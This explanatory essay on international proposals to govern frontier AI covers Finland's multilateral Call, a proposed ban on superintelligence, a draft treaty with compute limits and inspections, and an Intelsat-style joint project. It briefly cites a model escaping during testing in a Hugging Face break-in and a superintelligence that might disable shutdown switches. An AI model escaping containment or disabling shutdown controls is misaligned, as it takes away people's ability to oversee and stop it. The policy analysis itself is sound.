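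On 23 September the Security Council heard from Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, and from the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Shortly before the session began, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that France had organised it to discuss malicious uses of AI and the risk of losing control of advanced models. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were also invited to speak. Aguirre writes that the three executives asked for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

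The UN Security Council can issue orders that legally bind every UN member. In 2004 it ordered them all to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, and in principle it could order them to stop dangerous AI training. But it could not bind the United States or China, the states that matter most, without their consent, because each can veto such an order.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

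The text that the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
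3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Reports differ on how many countries signed the statement. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The numbers could grow, because the statement stayed open to leaders of other countries.

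Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. France, Britain and Japan later joined the Paris declaration, but the United States and China did not. Britain has also shown more interest in an international agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global one during Britain's coming G20 presidency. In November his government promised closer cooperation with Norway on AI, including its international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

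The Call's main weakness is that testing before deployment would come too late for a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. An institution that brings states together after AI has crossed a threshold could also act too late, because the dangerous model may already exist. Low thresholds would help, since governments would then meet while models were still fairly weak.

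A supporter could reply that an institution can start small and gain powers later. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, took on its main inspection work after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and gained wider rights to look for undeclared material from 1997. But this expansion took 40 years, and some people who run AI companies think the most dangerous period could begin within a year.

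### The case for a ban

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wants governments to go straight to a prohibition. The argument that Miotti made in June 2026 runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and no solution is in sight.
2. Even if one developer found a solution, another could go ahead without it.
3. So governments have to prevent superintelligence everywhere.
4. They can do this now, because building one would take scarce chips and enormous data centres.
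5. They may not be able to do it in a few years, when better algorithms and chips could make the project small enough to hide.

The fourth step has good support. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs to produce them. Large data centres use as much power as small cities. Researchers have used free satellite images to follow the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

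Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home first and then negotiate an agreement with other countries. Its members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter anyone outside the agreement from building it. He argues that no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower every government, including its own. This follows if nobody can control a superintelligence. But a government that expects to control one will think it has a very strong reason to build it, so the argument depends on persuading governments that they can't.

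His comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker. He points out that people also doubted nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But fear of retaliation probably did more than any treaty to prevent their use. He could more fairly cite the small number of countries that have built nuclear weapons.

In September, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. He had drafted a treaty three years earlier, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). It would ban any AI system whose development took more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, with yearly meetings to review the limit as algorithms improved.

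### How a prohibition would work

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most detailed draft treaty. It has 15 articles and defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, the draft limits the computing power used to train it.

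| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval in advance, and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from special exceptions |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by the middle of 2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The treaty body could allow larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

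To enforce the limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and house it at a declared site. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape registration could not easily break the ban. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

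Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power consumption, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training a large model needs much faster connections than running one. Chips that could report on their own use might eventually replace some inspectors, but Scher and colleagues thought secure versions were probably two to five years away.

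The limits on research are the most unusual part. States would ban work on better ways to train general AI, on spreading training across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Work on particular uses such as drug discovery could continue. Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked, and the United States and China would place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them essential to frontier work. They regret having to restrict research, but see no other way to stop better algorithms from making the compute limits useless.

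A state could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but during those months it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that a state might not keep a written promise to disarm as it leaves. The draft therefore mentions a stronger option, in which American and Chinese officials could each permanently shut down the other country's chips. That would make leaving less attractive, but a government might fear that its rival would use this power during an unrelated crisis.

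The ban has no end date and might last for decades. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build it. The ban itself would make these conditions hard to meet, because methods that work on permitted models might fail on a superintelligence, and researchers could not test them on more capable models. A defender of the ban could answer that this is a good reason to raise the limits slowly and stop at the first bad sign, which would not be possible in a race.

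### A joint project

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, tentatively favours a project led by the United States and other democracies. The project would first build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and then build superintelligence.

The AI project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. Its founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would fund the project, hire one or more existing companies to do the work, and agree not to train models using more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval.

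The monopoly is meant to give the project enough of a lead that it could pause for several months at a dangerous stage without being overtaken. To get that far ahead, Forethought would have the project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which would bring superintelligence closer. Forethought accepts this in return for the ability to stop and start, but that ability is worth having only if the project's managers really would stop.

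Votes would follow ownership:

| Owners | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that respect the project's limits, including non-members | 10% |
| Other members, including companies | 23% |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as which aims to give the system and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes. Forethought expects that giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions would make the plan more acceptable in Washington and less bureaucratic.

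The summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. That means six of the nine, so any four of the other founders could block the United States. The draft treaty text leaves this condition out. Under that text, companies may buy shares but may not vote with them. If they bought the whole 23%, and the count ignored their shares, the United States could make major decisions alone, because it would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%.

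Forethought also suggests physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut down the project's data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These safeguards might prevent a sudden American takeover, but they would do less against a slow one, because American engineers would have time to get round the switches. A superintelligence that nobody controlled might also disable the switches.

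Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* does not claim that a joint project is the right approach, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than others. A joint project would put more people in a position to object to an abuse of power than a project run by one state, but it would still build the kind of AI that a prohibition is meant to prevent.

### A state that refuses to join

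President Trump has made clear that the United States would refuse. In September he called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard it needed was a "high IQ" president, Roytburg reports.

An inspectorate can do little about this except close its members' markets, which would not put much pressure on a government that wanted superintelligence for its own use.

A prohibition could put a lot of pressure on a small country. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to outsiders, so joining would be the only reliable way to get them. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members would turn to sanctions, then sabotage, and finally military attacks on its data centres. They would have to explain each attack publicly and stop once the danger was over. They would promise not to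 treat another member's justified attack as aggression.

A state outside the treaty would have made no such promise, and if it had nuclear weapons it might retaliate. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and building a data centre is not obviously an armed attack. The other members would therefore have no safe way to stop the United States or China, so the treaty needs both from the start.

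Scher and colleagues accept this. They wrote that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but they expect leaders who understood the danger to want one. In the meantime they suggest smaller steps, beginning with joint declarations and chip tracking. The two governments would then set up secure communication channels, tell each other about their most important AI systems and give notice of very large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps, although nobody has promised to take the later ones.

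A joint project relies more on rewards. Under Forethought's plan, countries that don't join but respect the limit on training would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade. The other founders could offer the United States money, researchers and first claim on chips. If it still preferred to work alone, they could threaten to withhold the machines that chip factories need.

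China is a harder case because it would be joining a project in which its main rival held most of the votes. Forethought acknowledges that a coalition of democracies is less likely to include China than a UN project would be, and that this could lead to a race or a conflict. Intelsat had the same difficulty with the Soviet Union, which stayed out and set up its own network, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971. Two superintelligence projects would be in a race, whereas the two satellite networks could operate side by side without much harm.

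### A secret project

A government could sign a prohibition and then hide 1,000 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and can probably find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. By their figures, 1,000 chips would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days.

The draft sets its limit below the level that seemed dangerous with the methods of 2025, so the government could break it without building a superintelligence. The same 1,000 chips would take 32 years to reach 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Forethought's plan. To get there in one year, the government would have to hide about 32,000 chips, and a site that large should be visible from its power lines and heat. So a compute limit leaves a useful safety margin if some cheating goes undetected, as long as the methods stay the same.

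The draft's timetable is less convincing. It gives states 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 chips, but an appendix estimates that finding the smallest clusters would take until the second year. The appendix also estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for three hidden projects of 32,000 chips each.

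Whistleblowers could help fill the gap. The draft would protect them from punishment and offer them and their families asylum. To use invented numbers, if a secret project had 200 staff and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that somebody did. If the government chose its staff so carefully that each had only a 0.1% chance, this would fall to 18%. Despite the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme, no senior scientist from it defected to the West until 1989. Workers on a superintelligence might have more reason to speak up, since the project could kill them too.

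The draft treaty would let the United States or China block a surprise inspection of its own territory, which is an important weakness. A suspected country must let inspectors in within 24 hours once the treaty's executive council calls for an inspection, but the council acts only by consensus, and those two countries would be its first members. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both run their own intelligence operations and by sharing all of the treaty body's information with them. Blocking an inspection would also look very suspicious. Still, without an inspection, the other country would have to choose between ignoring the evidence and acting on it with sabotage or force.

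Members of a joint project might also cheat, by copying its methods into a secret national programme. Their researchers would be better trained for this than those of states that had signed a ban, because they would have spent years working at the frontier. Common safety standards give even less protection, because inspectors who visit only declared developers would never see a secret programme.

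### Algorithms that need less computing power

Every design that relies on counting chips gets weaker as developers learn to do more with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued under their treaty, a model equal to one that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take less than 10²² after a little over four years. Anybody with 16 chips could then train it in about a week without approval.

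Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed about sevenfold, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery like that could make the limits obsolete before anyone could lower them.

The treaty addresses improving algorithms mainly by limiting research. If those limits slowed the improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, the same change would take about 25 years. The treaty body could also lower the compute limits as algorithms improved. Miotti proposed this too in 2023, but a limit can easily become looser in effect if the figure stays the same. He and Scher's team both chose 10²⁴, about two years apart. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the later draft would allow models that would have taken roughly nine times as much computing at the time of the earlier one.

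AI systems that do research are a newer problem for the treaty. Officials can interview a few thousand researchers, but any company running a capable model could have thousands of copies looking for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 could not obviously contribute much to this work. If later ones could, inspectors would have to control what AI systems did after training, which would require much more intrusive checks. The draft expressed confidence that it would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but that was a judgement about 2025, and METR's November review of automated research gives reason to doubt that it still holds.

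Miotti argues that this gives supporters of a ban a reason to hurry, but it also gives supporters of a joint project an argument. A ban has to hold for as long as alignment remains unsolved, while a joint project needs its monopoly only until it has built a superintelligence it can control. If algorithms are going to make enforcement impossible in ten years anyway, it might be better to use those years to build a superintelligence carefully. But a project trying to finish before its monopoly ended would be under pressure to rush, just as it would be if it were competing with rivals.

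### Global rules run by two powers

The prohibition drafted by Scher and colleagues would apply to every country that joined, but the United States and China would run it. They would appoint the treaty body's director and set its budget, and either could veto its decisions. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The two countries' council could invite other countries to its discussions or make them full members, but would not have to. It could also amend the treaty without their votes.

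The defence of letting two powers set the limits is practical. No limit will work unless both accept it, and neither is likely to accept one that a majority of other states could change. Two governments can also react to a new discovery faster than 190 can. People in the other countries would still be safer, whether or not they had a vote.

That defence is stronger for a ban than for a joint project. A ban run by two powers gives neither of them a superintelligence to use against everyone else. Under Forethought's plan for a joint project, the countries with the most votes would also have the most say over what the system did.

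But under the draft, the United States and China could also end the ban by agreeing to raise the limits or start a project of their own, and the other members could not stop them. A fairly small change would reduce this danger. The two powers could still tighten the rules quickly, but loosening them would also require the consent of a large majority of the other members. Washington and Beijing might object, but they would be just as protected from each other as before.
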